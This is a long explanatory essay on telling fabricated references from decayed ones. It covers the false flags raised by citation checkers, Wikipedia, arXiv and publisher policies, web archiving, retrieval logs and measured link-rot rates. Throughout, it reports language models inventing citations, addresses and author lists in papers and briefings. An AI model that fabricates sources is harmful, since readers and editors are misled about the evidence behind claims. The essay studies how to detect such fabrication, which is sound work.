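A more detailed breakdown comes from Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, who developed Hallucinator, one of the five tools in the table. They ran it on 50 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference that were already known to contain fabricated references. The tool extracted 2,649 references and flagged 172. A manual check confirmed 107 as fabricated, including references to real papers with invented authors, and cleared the other 65:

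- In 32 cases the software had misread the PDF. For example, it had taken author names or the name of a journal as part of the title.
- In 23 cases the authors in the paper and the database differed for innocent reasons. Some references to book chapters named the book's editor, and some company reports listed the company as the author. For eight references the database had returned an empty author list.
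- In 10 cases the tool had read the reference correctly, but none of its sources had the work. These included old papers and links to datasets.

Gaps in the databases therefore caused only 10 of the 65 false flags. Better catalogues would not have prevented the other 55, so it matters whether an auditor works from the PDF or from the authors' original bibliography file.

The records that checkers rely on contain errors too. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose listed authors did not seem to match the record in the digital library of the ACM, a publisher of computer science research. In 229 cases, the largest category, the reference was correct in the published PDF but wrong in the library's copy. In one record, the name "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants of real references. Denny and colleagues then searched by hand for the 464 most suspicious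 references, drawn from this group and from references that had no match in the library. They confirmed that 30 of these (6.5%) were fabricated.

A search can also fail because a title has been translated. The program chairs of ICLR (2026), a large machine learning conference, checked the references in submissions against several databases and a web search. They reported a "significant false positive rate" and gave the example of authors who had translated a paper's title into English. CiteAudit would probably reject such a reference too, because it requires academic titles to match word for word.

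When fabrication is rare, most flags can be wrong even if a tool flags few real references. Hallucinator wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the real references in the NeurIPS papers, but 62% of its flags were correct because Stringhini and Blackburn had chosen papers with known fabrications. In papers like İlter's, with a fabrication rate of 0.14%, only about one flag in 19 would be correct even if the tool caught every fabrication. Kim and colleagues assumed a rate of 2%, at which about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most precise independent checker they tested, would be correct.

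### Strict definitions and human review

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, tried to limit false flags by counting a reference as hallucinated only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. They don't count a wrong year or venue, a preprint that has since appeared in a journal, or small differences in names. Their tool, RefChecker, looks for each reference in several databases and runs a web search for those it can't resolve.

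Researchers applied RefChecker to accepted papers from the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and from the computer security conference USENIX Security. Usually less than 1% of references were likely hallucinated, but in 2025, about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two such references.

The low rates are hard to reconcile with Badalova and Mayr's test, in which RefChecker flagged half of the real references. If it had done so here, the rate would have been near 50%. Badalova and Mayr may have counted milder warnings as flags, or the tool may have worked poorly on their PDFs.

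The figure of one paper in twenty is less certain than the low overall rate. The NeurIPS papers that Stringhini and Blackburn checked had 53 references on average. If a tool wrongly flagged just 0.7% of real references at random, about one in twenty papers of that length would have two or more flags even if none of their references were fabricated. False flags are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Russinovich and colleagues also found that rates rose at several of the conferences after the release of ChatGPT, and a constant error rate would not produce a rise.

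Conference organizers have dealt with the uncertainty by adding human checks. At ICLR, at least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references before the chairs rejected it, and authors could appeal. The organizers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted. An automated system had flagged suspicious references, and human experts reviewed every one to confirm that the cited work did not exist. Auditors can therefore require confirmation and still find many fabrications.

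Some references remain *unresolved*, meaning the checks so far can neither confirm them nor show that they are fabricated. CiteAudit has no such verdict and must label every reference real or fake. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) describes a benchmark with a third label, "potential". This label covers nicknames and different spellings of names from other alphabets, non-academic sources that bibliographic databases can't verify, and minor details that no public source records. A separate category is useful only if the auditor doesn't later count part of it as fabricated, as İlter's adjustment shows.

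### What lenient matching lets through

Presuming that sources exist can let fabricated references through, because many contain enough real information to pass a lenient check. In the revision, İlter found that nine of the 13 fabrications were chimeric, and an automated comparison of authors caught only two of the nine. The confidence interval around 0.14% accounts for sampling error but not for fabrications that the audit missed, so the true rate could be higher.

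Denny and colleagues found a similar mixture. Of their 30 fabricated references, 17 had the title of a real paper, so a checker that compared only titles would have passed more than half of them. All 17 had at least some invented authors. Seven of the 17 also named at least one of the paper's real authors, so they would have passed a check that accepted any overlap in names.

İlter's first version was too lenient with some references and too strict with others. It accepted any reference whose DOI or arXiv number worked, without checking that the identifier belonged to the cited paper. Its cut-off of 85 also meant that an 80-character title could differ from the real one by 12 characters and still count as valid. Kim and colleagues found that almost every model had the most trouble catching titles with one or two words changed and real titles with another paper's authors.

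Requiring an exact match on authors would catch more chimeric references, but it would also flag the book chapters and company reports that caused Hallucinator's false alarms. Denny and colleagues found many real references with one or more authors missing, sometimes from the middle of the list. An auditor can treat omitted names differently from invented ones, because leaving out a name is an ordinary human mistake, while a list of people who never wrote the paper is positive evidence of fabrication.

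Even people who know the literature well can have trouble recognizing a plausible fabricated reference. When Stringhini and Blackburn used Hallucinator to screen submissions to a social computing conference, one fabricated reference listed another of the conference's chairs as an author. Its title was so similar to that of one of the chair's real papers that the chair had to check their own publication list to be sure they hadn't written it.

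## The view that whoever cites must be able to produce the source

The archive test and the presumption that sources exist both require an outsider to work out what happened to a reference. This takes a lot of effort, as the manual searches by Denny and colleagues and the human reviews at ICLR showed. On a third view, the person who cites is responsible for this work. They have the source open, or should have, and can save a copy in about a minute, while a reader three years later may have no way to recover it. The citer should therefore be able to produce the source when someone asks. If they can't, the claim loses its support, whether the reference was fabricated or has decayed.

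An editor can apply this rule without deciding whether a reference is more likely to be fabricated or decayed. Even if the editor thinks a dead link has probably decayed, they may remove the claim until someone finds the source.

The argument works best for recent text. Suppose a report is a week old and one of its links is already dead. The model may have invented the address, or it may have recalled a real page that was removed years ago. In both cases, nobody read the page while preparing the report. The page could also have disappeared during that week, or the site could be blocking the checker, but the citer can easily show this with a saved copy. A dead link in a ten-year-old report is much weaker evidence of carelessness, because careful writers' links die too.

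Amartya Kumar and Riya Nalwa, co-founders of the Oryx Centre, took this approach when they audited 194 citations in 30 AI-written research briefings. Kumar describes the audit in *Not wrong. Just untraceable* (On Line Opinion, 2026). They verified 50 citations and found 95 broken. Another 17 led to real sources that didn't match the claim, and one had no link. For the remaining 31, they could not establish whether the source supported the claim. Kumar proposes printing the verdict next to each claim, including "not established", because readers can't otherwise tell an unverifiable footnote from a sound one. Thirty briefings are too few to give a general failure rate.

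### Wikipedia's rules for AI-written text

On English Wikipedia, readers must be able to trace any statement to a reliable published source. Under Wikipedia's information page on large language models, an editor who adds or restores text known to come from a language model must show that it complies with the site's policies. Other editors can act against the text without first finding a specific error. The information page is not a policy, but in March 2026 editors adopted a guideline that also restricts AI-generated text. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the guideline bars such text from new and existing articles, though editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing.

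Wikipedia editors usually decide whether to delete an article in a discussion that lasts about a week. But if an editor has a history of using AI, Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows others to revert that editor's changes without reviewing them. Anyone who wants to restore the text must review it first, which, according to that page, may involve checking that the cited sources are reliable and support the content. Editors who repeatedly restore text that breaks the rules will probably face sanctions.

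In August 2025, Wikipedia editors extended *speedy deletion*, in which one person flags a page and an administrator deletes it without a discussion, to AI-written articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* describes two conditions that could qualify an article, which are remarks meant for the chatbot's user and clearly wrong citations. Such citations include links to papers that don't exist and links to unrelated work, such as a paper on a beetle species in an article about computer science. Ilyas Lebleu, who helped write the criterion, told 404 Media that users who leave a chatbot's remarks in an article have evidently not reviewed the rest of it. The same reasoning applies to users who leave in a citation they could have found to be wrong by clicking the link.

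The criterion has always been narrow. In late 2025, Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* described it as covering pages that only a language model could plausibly have produced and that no human had reasonably reviewed. In August 2026, *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reported that editors had amended it to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and added more technical indicators.

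In speedy deletion, bad citations count as evidence that nobody reviewed the page, so administrators still need to tell fabricated references from decayed ones, at least roughly. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing suggests looking at the article's age. Links normally take time to break, so several broken links in a new article are a strong sign of AI, particularly if web archives have no copies. If each link in a new article has a 5% chance of being broken, and links break independently, the chance that at least three out of five are broken is about one in 860. But links to the same site don't break independently, since one redesign can break them all.

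The advice page also lists innocent explanations. A link may work only for people with access through a university library, or a bot may have damaged the address while tidying it. An address missing its first or last few characters suggests that a human copied it badly. Links to unrelated work can be innocent too. Between 2018 and 2023, a design problem in Wikipedia's editing software led many editors to insert references to the wrong medical papers, including an article about rat livers in a list of Disney television films.

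Press summaries tend to omit these conditions. The A.V. Club's *Read this*, which quotes The Verge, lists dead links as "non-existent references", along with DOIs that lead nowhere and ISBNs with invalid checksums. An ISBN, the number that identifies a book, includes a check digit that software can test without looking anything up. A bad check digit may be a typing error, but it can't result from decay, as a dead link can.

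In older articles, Wikipedia's editors treat a dead link as something to repair. The general advice is not to remove a citation just because its link no longer works, since the page may have moved within the same site. A program called InternetArchiveBot also adds archived copies to citations with dead links. A decayed reference usually takes only a few minutes to repair, whereas an editor who adds fabricated references can lose the whole page.

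### A one-year ban from arXiv

The preprint server arXiv penalizes the authors themselves. On May 14, 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. According to the blog Economist Writing Every Day, the ban applies to every listed author because arXiv's code of conduct holds each one fully responsible for the whole paper. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after the ban, arXiv will accept an author's new papers only if a reputable outlet has already accepted them.

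The examples in CERN Courier (2026) include citations to non-existent papers and remarks the model left in, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. A dead link to a real report doesn't resemble any of these, so in practice the rule separates fabricated references from decayed ones.

The high threshold also protects authors from faulty software. Where fabrication is as rare as İlter found, most of the software's flags are wrong, so moderators who relied on them alone would mostly suspend innocent people. Checking each flag by hand avoids this but takes time, and arXiv receives tens of thousands of papers a month. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but warned that enforcing it at scale might be impossible.

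### What journal publishers do

Publishers have rarely acted against papers with fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) covers an audit that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in The Lancet. They found 4,406 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. As of the audit in February 2026, publishers had done nothing about more than 98% of those papers.

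Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that when a new submission contains concerning references, it returns the article to the author. It usually rejects a manuscript if these references make up more than a small proportion of the total or substantially damage the manuscript's integrity. This policy comes close to putting the whole burden on the citer, because the publisher doesn't have to determine whether a reference was fabricated or has decayed before sending the article back. The author can then supply a new address or a saved copy for a decayed reference, but can only delete or replace a fabricated one.

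The publisher PLOS does not automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct. Renee Hoch, its head of publication ethics, said that misconduct involves intent and that the author's institution decides whether it occurred. An author can therefore be responsible for a fabricated reference without being guilty of misconduct.

Editors and researchers disagree about whether a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that it should, because authors accept responsibility for everything in their paper. They also think retractions might make other authors check their references. David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks it depends on how much the reference matters to the study's results. Topaz takes a similar position, and would correct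 rather than retract papers with only one or two apparently fabricated references if those references were incidental. Such papers made up 91% of the affected papers in the audit, though in one paper 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated.

Resnik and Topaz have the better argument on penalties. Bauchner and Rivara are right that authors must answer for their references, but that doesn't determine how severe the penalty should be. If an author invents nothing, trusts a chatbot for one background reference and admits the error, a correction repairs the record. Retraction would also remove results that didn't depend on the reference.

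### Saving the page when citing it

Anyone who might later have to produce a cited web page should save a copy while it is still online. Relying on an archive's software to find the page is risky. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* estimates that the Wayback Machine has preserved roughly 15% of the otherwise dead pages in Pew's study of link rot.

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab launched Perma.cc in 2013 for courts, academic journals, libraries and faculty, after studies found many dead links in judicial opinions and scholarly articles. Unlike the Wayback Machine, which crawls the web, Perma.cc saves a page only when a user with an account asks it to. It gives the saved copy a permanent address and stores both a file that can replay the page and a screenshot.

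A capture made and kept by an outside organization is good evidence of what the cited page contained on that day. It doesn't show that the author read the page or that the page supports the claim. The capture date matters because an author could request the capture only after someone questioned the reference, by which time the text might have changed. Users can also keep captures private, in which case they are useful only if the owner agrees to share them.

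The Wayback Machine can also save pages on request. According to Wikipedia's help page on archiving a source, a user who looks up an address sees either the dates of existing copies or an invitation to save the page. But Wikipedia's page on archiving your sources warns that the Wayback Machine has blacklisted some sites and can't make working copies of others for technical reasons, and recommends trying another archive.

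The archive test would be much stronger if citers routinely saved their sources. If they saved 99% of the real pages they cited, a missing copy would multiply the odds of fabrication by about 100, compared with five if they saved 80%. However, software that saves every cited address would also save error pages. An invented address on a site with soft 404s could then have an archived copy, so an auditor would have to read the copy.

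### Dated links and searches across archives

A citation can include the saved copy as well as the original address. Wikipedia's help page on using the Wayback Machine describes a format with four parts: the original address, the address of the archived copy, the date of the copy, and the date the editor visited the page. Wayback Machine addresses contain the time of capture to the second, followed by the original address, so a reader who has only the archive link can still tell what the author cited and when the archive copied it.

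The capture date and the visit date can be far apart. In one example on the help page, the archive captured a web page on September 30, 2002, but the citation gives July 6, 2005 as the visit date. The copy shows that the page existed, but the editor may have read a different version almost three years later. An author who saves the page on the day of reading avoids this problem. A visit date without a saved copy proves very little, because the author or the model typed it in.

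If a citation gives no archived copy, the reader can look for one with Memento, which searches several web archives at once. The search includes Perma.cc's public captures. An audit that looks only in the Wayback Machine, as the one by Rao and colleagues did, would miss a page that an author had saved only in another archive. A successful Memento search shows that an archive captured something at the address, but a failed one is much less informative, because Memento relies on stored results for speed, and when these are out of date it often misses copies that exist. An auditor should search the individual archives before concluding that there is no copy.

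### When the archive itself fails

Archives can fail too, as WebCite did. Gunther Eysenbach conceived it in 1997 to save web pages that scholars cited, and by 2008 more than 200 journals had begun to use it routinely. In 2013 its operators tried to raise $22,500 to keep it running and modernize it. It stopped accepting new pages in July 2019, and from about October 29, 2021 to June 24, 2023, none of its saved copies were available. They came back afterwards, but the site is still often offline.

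During those 20 months, an author who had cited a page responsibly and saved it in WebCite could not have produced the saved copy. If the original page had also disappeared, an auditor could easily have mistaken the reference for a fabricated one. WebCite has passed content to other preservation projects, including the Internet Archive, so some of the pages probably had a second copy. Authors can protect themselves by saving important pages in two archives and keeping the original address in the citation. If they cite only the archive's address, a reader may not know what to look for when the archive goes offline.

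### What a retrieval log can prove

An AI system could keep similar proof in its retrieval log. If the log shows that the search tool opened an address and received the page, the source existed at that time, and a later failure to load the page means the reference has decayed. If an address is missing from a complete log, the model must have recalled it, guessed it or copied it from the user's prompt. That makes fabrication more likely but doesn't prove it, since models can recall real addresses.

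A log that lists only addresses can't settle a dispute about content drift, because it doesn't preserve what the pages contained. To settle one, the system would have to keep the text of each page. It could also keep a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text changes. The fingerprint can't reconstruct a lost page, but it can confirm that a copy from somewhere else matches what the system read.

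Search results are weaker evidence than opened pages. Tay points out in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that long before chatbots, people cited non-existent papers because they made typing errors or copied references they had not read. A model that searches for such a paper may find other pages that cite it and conclude that it is real, and the log would then contain genuine search results for a work that nobody wrote. To rule this out, the log has to show that the system opened the work itself or its publisher's record.

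Without the log, readers sometimes find traces of a search in the text. ChatGPT may add a tracking tag with its own name to the end of a link. The advice page on signs of AI writing treats the tag as near-conclusive evidence that ChatGPT was involved, but not that it wrote the text, because some editors use ChatGPT only to find sources. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* describes placeholder codes that ChatGPT leaves behind when it tries to add an external link. These codes show that something went wrong with the citation, but a reader can't open them to identify the source.

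### Paywalls, costs and fragile pages

Requiring authors to produce their sources doesn't have to rule out sources that aren't open to everyone. An author who read an article through a library subscription may have no right to publish a copy, but can still give the DOI and page number or show the article privately to an editor. Confidential documents are harder, because the public can't check them at all. Wikipedia avoids the problem by requiring published sources. A journal or employer could instead let one trusted person inspect the document and record that it exists.

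Copyright can also make saved copies unavailable. After a valid complaint from a copyright holder, WebCite moved its copy of the page to a closed archive. People who needed it for a legal dispute could pay $200 for up to five captures. An author who had kept a private copy would not have depended on that service.

Independent writers can more fairly complain about the cost of saving pages than large organizations can. Until January 2019, Perma.cc gave individual users with free accounts ten captures a month, so a writer with 60 links would have needed six months to save them all. The Wayback Machine is free, and at a minute per link the same writer could finish in an hour. If an AI system cites 60 pages, software can save them automatically. Under a reasonable rule, small authors would save the sources that their main claims depend on, and companies whose products generate citations in bulk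 would have to do more.

Shared responsibility creates another problem. Under arXiv's rule, a co-author who ran the experiments and never touched the bibliography can lose a year of submissions along with the person who pasted in the references. Three authors can each check the whole bibliography, but in a collaboration of several hundred, it makes more sense for one named person to check the references and for the others to confirm that this happened.

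Someone who publishes an AI-written report often can't produce the system's log because the vendor doesn't supply it, and it would be unfair to demand a log they never received. They can still open each link before publication and save the page, which is better evidence of its content than a list of visited addresses. When a chatbot answers a reader directly, there is no author to do this. Only the vendor could have saved the pages at the time, so the burden should fall on the vendor.

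Citers may be unable to produce a source through no fault of their own. A researcher in Shanghai may cite a local government page that blocks foreign visitors, including an archive's software, and the government may later delete the page. The researcher might then have only a screenshot, which is easy to fake. A strict rule would discourage people from citing such pages, even when they are the best evidence of what an official body published.

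The fairest policy sets different standards for removing a claim and for punishing its author. An editor can remove or mark a claim when nobody can produce its source, because readers cannot check it. A ban or a finding of misconduct should require evidence that the reference was fabricated or that the author never checked it. Wikipedia's repair of old links and arXiv's demand for incontrovertible evidence both fit this approach. Wikipedia's presumptive removal fits less well, because an editor with a history of AI use can lose sound contributions along with bad ones, although anyone may restore them after a review.

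Requiring the citer to produce the source also doesn't help people who need to know why a citation failed. Kumar counted a citation as broken if its link led nowhere or if the source had never existed. Someone revising one of the briefings could treat all 95 broken citations alike and remove or replace them, but a developer could not tell from that count what to repair in the system that wrote them.

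## How fast real web references decay

About half of the 194 citations in Kumar's AI-written briefings were broken. Decay could explain that many only if real web pages disappear fast enough, and published estimates of the rate vary widely. A 2026 estimate implies that half of all addresses are gone after 2.2 years, while the figures in a large 2024 study imply something closer to 15 years.

### Measurements from 2026

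The estimate of 2.2 years comes from Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*. They used 15 crawls of German university websites, made between December 2013 and December 2021. They didn't request old addresses to see whether they failed. Instead, they counted how many addresses from one crawl turned up again in a later one, and fitted a formula to the overlap:

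overlap = *c* × *α*^*t*

Here *t* is the number of years between the two crawls, *c* is the share of reachable pages that a single crawl picks up, and *α* is the share of addresses that survive a year. The best fit was 0.46 for *c* and 0.73 for *α*, so about 27% of addresses drop out each year. This probably overstates link rot, because crawlers find pages by following links and miss a working address once no other page links to it.

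University repositories, the online collections where researchers deposit papers and data, seem to last much longer. Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure*, tested the home page addresses of 3,751 European repositories and found 824 (22%) dead. In 751 cases the domain name no longer existed. They spread these losses over 23 years and calculated a decline of 1.07% a year. But many of the repositories opened partway through that period, so the yearly risk to each one must be higher. If they had existed for 12 years on average, the same losses would mean about 2% a year. A repository can also keep its home page while the addresses of individual papers stop working.

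News links fall in between. Internet Archive staff collected about 88,000 external links from New York Times pages published in 2013 and reported in April 2026 that 40% were dead.

### Why the figures differ so much

Researchers disagree about what counts as a failure. Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) sampled pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of regular web snapshots, for *When Online Content Disappears*, the Pew study that Rao and colleagues cite. They counted a page as gone only if its domain had failed or the server returned one of nine codes, such as 404 or 503. Pages that returned a 403, soft 404s and most time-outs did not count as gone. By this cautious standard, 25% of the pages were gone, 16% from sites that otherwise worked and 9% because the whole site had disappeared.

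*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group, 2024) reported that 65% of its sample of web addresses was dead. The group counted every 400-level code, time-out and server error as a death, so some of the dead pages had probably only blocked the checker. The sample was also older, because the group drew it from the Wayback Machine and aimed for about a million addresses from each year since 1996. *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes the sampling in more detail.

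Neither team checked whether the surviving pages still held the original content, but Zittrain, Albert and Lessig did in *Perma* (2014). Of the 555 links they found in US Supreme Court opinions, 353 returned the success code 200. When they compared those 353 pages with the footnotes that cited them, only 277 still had the cited material. Half of the links had therefore failed, although a status check alone would have counted 36% as failures. Most of the hidden failures were redirects or soft 404s, and only five were updated pages.

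Zittrain and colleagues also reported that more than 70% of the links in three Harvard law journals had failed. This figure is too high because the sample they checked by hand contained too many links with error codes, and they didn't adjust for that. Between 60% and 67% of each journal's links returned a 200 status code, and 64% to 68% of the ones checked by hand from that group still worked. If all the other links were dead, the true failure rate was between 55% and 62%, depending on the journal.

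Estimates of content drift depend even more on the definition. Macgregor and Davidson summarize a 2016 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that more than 75% of the web references in scholarly articles led to content that had changed since the author cited it. In a 2017 study of doctoral theses, Massicotte and Botter put content drift at about 50% and link rot at 23%. These figures are compatible with the five updated pages in the Supreme Court sample, because a page can change substantially and still contain the cited passage. Drift is a plausible explanation when a live page doesn't contain a claim that a writer took from it years ago, but a poor one if the writer read the page yesterday.

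Decay rates also depend on whether a study counts links or the documents that contain them. Macgregor and Davidson write that Klein and colleagues found reference rot in a fifth of links in 2014. But *URL Extraction from Scholarly Documents* (2026) lists that paper under a title that says one in five *articles* suffers from it. The two rates can be very different. Chapekis and colleagues found that only 5% of the external links on news pages were broken, yet 23% of the pages had at least one broken link.

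Some kinds of address also last longer than others. Among the dead addresses that Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group studied, home pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and pages deeper in a site only 1.3 years. Briney (2024), in *Measuring data rot*, tested 2,166 links to research data shared by one university's researchers. Only 1.7% of the DOIs no longer led to the data, compared with 5.9% of the ordinary web addresses.

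The highest widely cited figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Stox (2024), in *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years*, used its data on links to about two million websites. Ahrefs tracks whether a link between two sites still exists, so a link can count as lost when someone edits or deletes the page containing it, even if the destination still works. An auditor shouldn't use this figure as the chance that a cited page is gone.

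A dead address doesn't always mean the source is lost. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) describes a study from 2000 in which 23% to 53% of the addresses in computer science papers were invalid. The researchers reduced the inaccessible share to 3% with a partly manual search.

The table compares the main samples.

| Study | Sample | Age when checked | What counted as lost | Share lost |
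|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris and colleagues | Addresses on German university sites | Up to 8 years between crawls | Missing from a later crawl, after allowing for coverage | 27% a year |
| Macgregor and Davidson | 3,751 repository home pages | Up to more than 20 years | Error code or failed domain | 22% |
| Internet Archive | 88,000 links in New York Times pages | More than 10 years | Error code or failed connection | 40% |
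| Chapekis and colleagues | 1 million pages from Common Crawl | 6 months to 10.5 years | Nine error codes or failed domain | 25% |
| Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group | 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine | 2 to 27 years | Any error, including time-outs | 65% |
| Zittrain and colleagues | 555 links in Supreme Court opinions | About 1 to 17 years | Error code, or a working page without the cited material | 50% |

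### A decay rate needs an age

Most of these percentages mix links of very different ages, so they are almost useless for judging a particular dead link. A study published in the Columbia Journalism Review found that 25% of the links from New York Times articles to specific pages on other sites had rotted. The rate was 6% for links from 2018, 43% for links from 2008 and 72% for links from 1998.

Age can also make one group of links look worse than another. In the same study, about 36% of links in the Sports section had rotted, compared with 13% of those in The Upshot, the paper's data journalism section. The Columbia Journalism Review attributes much of this gap to age, because the average Sports link was almost nine years old and the average Upshot link about four.

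To turn a percentage into a rate, an auditor has to know how long the pages had to die. Chapekis and colleagues found that 38% of pages from the 2013 crawl had gone by autumn 2023, about ten and a half years later. Suppose that the same share *r* of the surviving pages disappeared every year. Then:

(1 − *r*)^10.5 = 0.62

This gives an *r* of about 4.5% a year, or 4.7% with the interval rounded to ten years. At that rate, about 0.1% of pages become inaccessible within a week, 0.4% within a month and 9% within two years.

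Suppose an assistant writes an answer with 40 links, and an auditor who checks them the same afternoon finds four dead. If the assistant's search tool had visited every page within the past week, decay at these rates should have killed an average of about 0.04 links. If links die independently, the chance of four or more dying would be around one in ten million. The auditor would have to look for another cause, such as fabricated links or sites that block the link checker.

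But if the assistant took the addresses from a search index or training text that was two years old, three or four of them should have stopped working through decay alone, so the same four dead links would be ordinary. Decay is therefore counted from when the page was last collected for the index or training text, which may be long before the assistant wrote the answer.

That date is hard to establish for an address that a model recalls from training, because the model's training cut-off gives only the latest possibility. According to *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, 2026), Common Crawl data underlies the web text used to train GPT, Llama and other models, and its archives go back to 2013. A model released this year could therefore reproduce an address from a page that a crawler last visited more than a decade ago. The Pew sample is a reasonable guide to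 how many such addresses no longer work, since it comes from the same archive. It may somewhat overstate the number, because models best recall what appears often in their training text, and pages that many others cite probably last longer than average.

Links can also stop working before anyone checks them. Rao and colleagues tested links in reports that other researchers had collected earlier, so some of the dead links may have worked when the AI systems wrote the reports.

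### Why young pages die faster

A constant decay rate fits the Pew data badly for recent pages. The last column of this table shows what a steady loss of 4.5% a year would produce.

| Year of crawl | Approximate age | Gone by autumn 2023 | Gone at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 months | 8% | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% | 7% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 11% |
| 2019 | 4.5 years | 32% | 19% |
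| 2017 | 6.5 years | 26% | 26% |
| 2015 | 8.5 years | 31% | 32% |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 38% |

Losses among pages up to two and a half years old were two to four times what the constant rate would give. The measured figures suggest that about 18% of pages are gone after two years, twice the 9% calculated above. In the example of 40 links, a two-year-old index would then account for about seven dead links.

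However, the table compares pages from different crawls rather than following the same pages over time, and Common Crawl may have collected more short-lived pages in some years than in others. That would explain why more pages had gone from the 2019 crawl than from the 2017 one. Some of the 8% loss among the youngest pages may also be checker error. Losses rise by about seven percentage points a year across the three most recent crawls. If that trend held back to the day of the crawl, 4% or 5% of pages would already have been dead by then. Either many pages disappear within weeks, or the checker wrongly failed a few percent of live ones.

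Older research also suggests that references are less likely to go inactive as they age. *Is This a Good Title?*, a 2010 paper on finding missing web pages, cites a study by Dellavalle and colleagues in which 3.8% of references were inactive after 3 months, 10% after 15 months and 13% after 27 months. If the references were otherwise alike, the yearly rate of loss was about 14% in the first 3 months, 6% over the next year and 3% over the year after that.

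Social media posts can disappear even faster. Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly five million tweets in spring 2023 and found that 10% had disappeared within a week and 15% within a month. About 6% disappeared and later came back, for instance because an account had been temporarily private. A cited tweet can therefore decay within a week, which would be unusually fast for an average web page.

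Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group reports a median lifespan of 2.3 years, but that figure covers only addresses that were already dead. Leaving out the survivors makes pages seem shorter-lived than they are, so the figure is weaker evidence of early death than it appears. The same problem affects the group's finding that newer home pages had a median lifespan of 2.6 years. A home page that the Wayback Machine first copied in 2015 and that was dead by 2023 can't have lasted more than about eight years, however long other pages from that year survive.

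Not every study shows a falling rate. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* reports Spinellis's finding that 28% of the addresses cited in two computing magazines were unavailable after five years and 41% after seven. These figures imply a loss of about 6% a year for the younger links and 7% for the older ones. Changes in citation habits may explain this. *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* notes that addresses from 1995 and 1996 decayed faster than those from 1997 and 1998, probably because authors had begun to cite more durable pages and sites were better maintained.

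The death rate can fall even if individual pages don't become safer with age, because fragile pages die first and leave the durable ones. Suppose half of all pages have a 50% chance of dying each year and the other half have a 2% chance. In the first year, 26% of the pages die. By the tenth year, almost all the fragile pages have gone, and only about 2% of the remaining pages die that year.

The German university crawls provide some evidence for such a mixture. In the first analysis, a single constant rate fitted the overlaps between crawls very well. But when Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano also counted the new addresses in each crawl, the two measurements implied different survival rates. They could largely reconcile the two rates by assuming that about 6% of addresses were permanent and the rest turned over faster. For whole domains in Common Crawl, the permanent share was about 40%.

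An auditor should consider both the kind of page a reference points to and how long ago a crawler copied it. A government home page that was already ten years old when it was copied has survived the early period when pages are most likely to disappear, and will probably still be there two years later. A job advertisement or an event page may be gone in a month.

### Links that were dead on the day of writing

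People also cite pages that have already disappeared. Macgregor and Davidson searched a large collection of open research papers and found 12,040 works that referred to content in dead European repositories. For 10,375 of these, they could compare the publication date with the date the repository died. In 2,801 cases (27%, although they write "almost 37%" in the text), the repository had died before the work came out, typically two years before and in some cases as many as 17.

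The 27% is a share of the works that cite a now-dead repository, not of all papers. The dates of death are approximate because Macgregor and Davidson used the date of the last Wayback Machine copy, which is too early if the archive stopped crawling the repository while it was still online. Some links may also have died between writing and publication, which can be many months apart.

Still, these delays can't plausibly explain a gap of ten years or more. Macgregor and Davidson suspect that authors work from PDFs and addresses saved in reference managers without reopening the links. A model that recalls an old address from its training text produces decayed references in much the same way. So if a link was already dead on the day of writing, nobody checked it that day, but the source may have existed.

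### Comparison groups

No single decay rate suits every kind of link, so an auditor can learn more by checking a comparison group of links that should decay in the same way but that no language model wrote. If the AI system's links fail much more often than those in the group, ordinary decay probably isn't the whole explanation.

Ahrefs has published the largest comparison of this kind, using its own commercial data. Law (2025), in *How Often Do AI Assistants Hallucinate Links?*, looked at addresses that people had visited from six AI assistants on websites that use Ahrefs' analytics tool. He counted a page as dead if its title contained "404" or "not found". The average rate of dead pages was 0.43% for the assistants, almost three times the 0.15% for addresses visited from Google.

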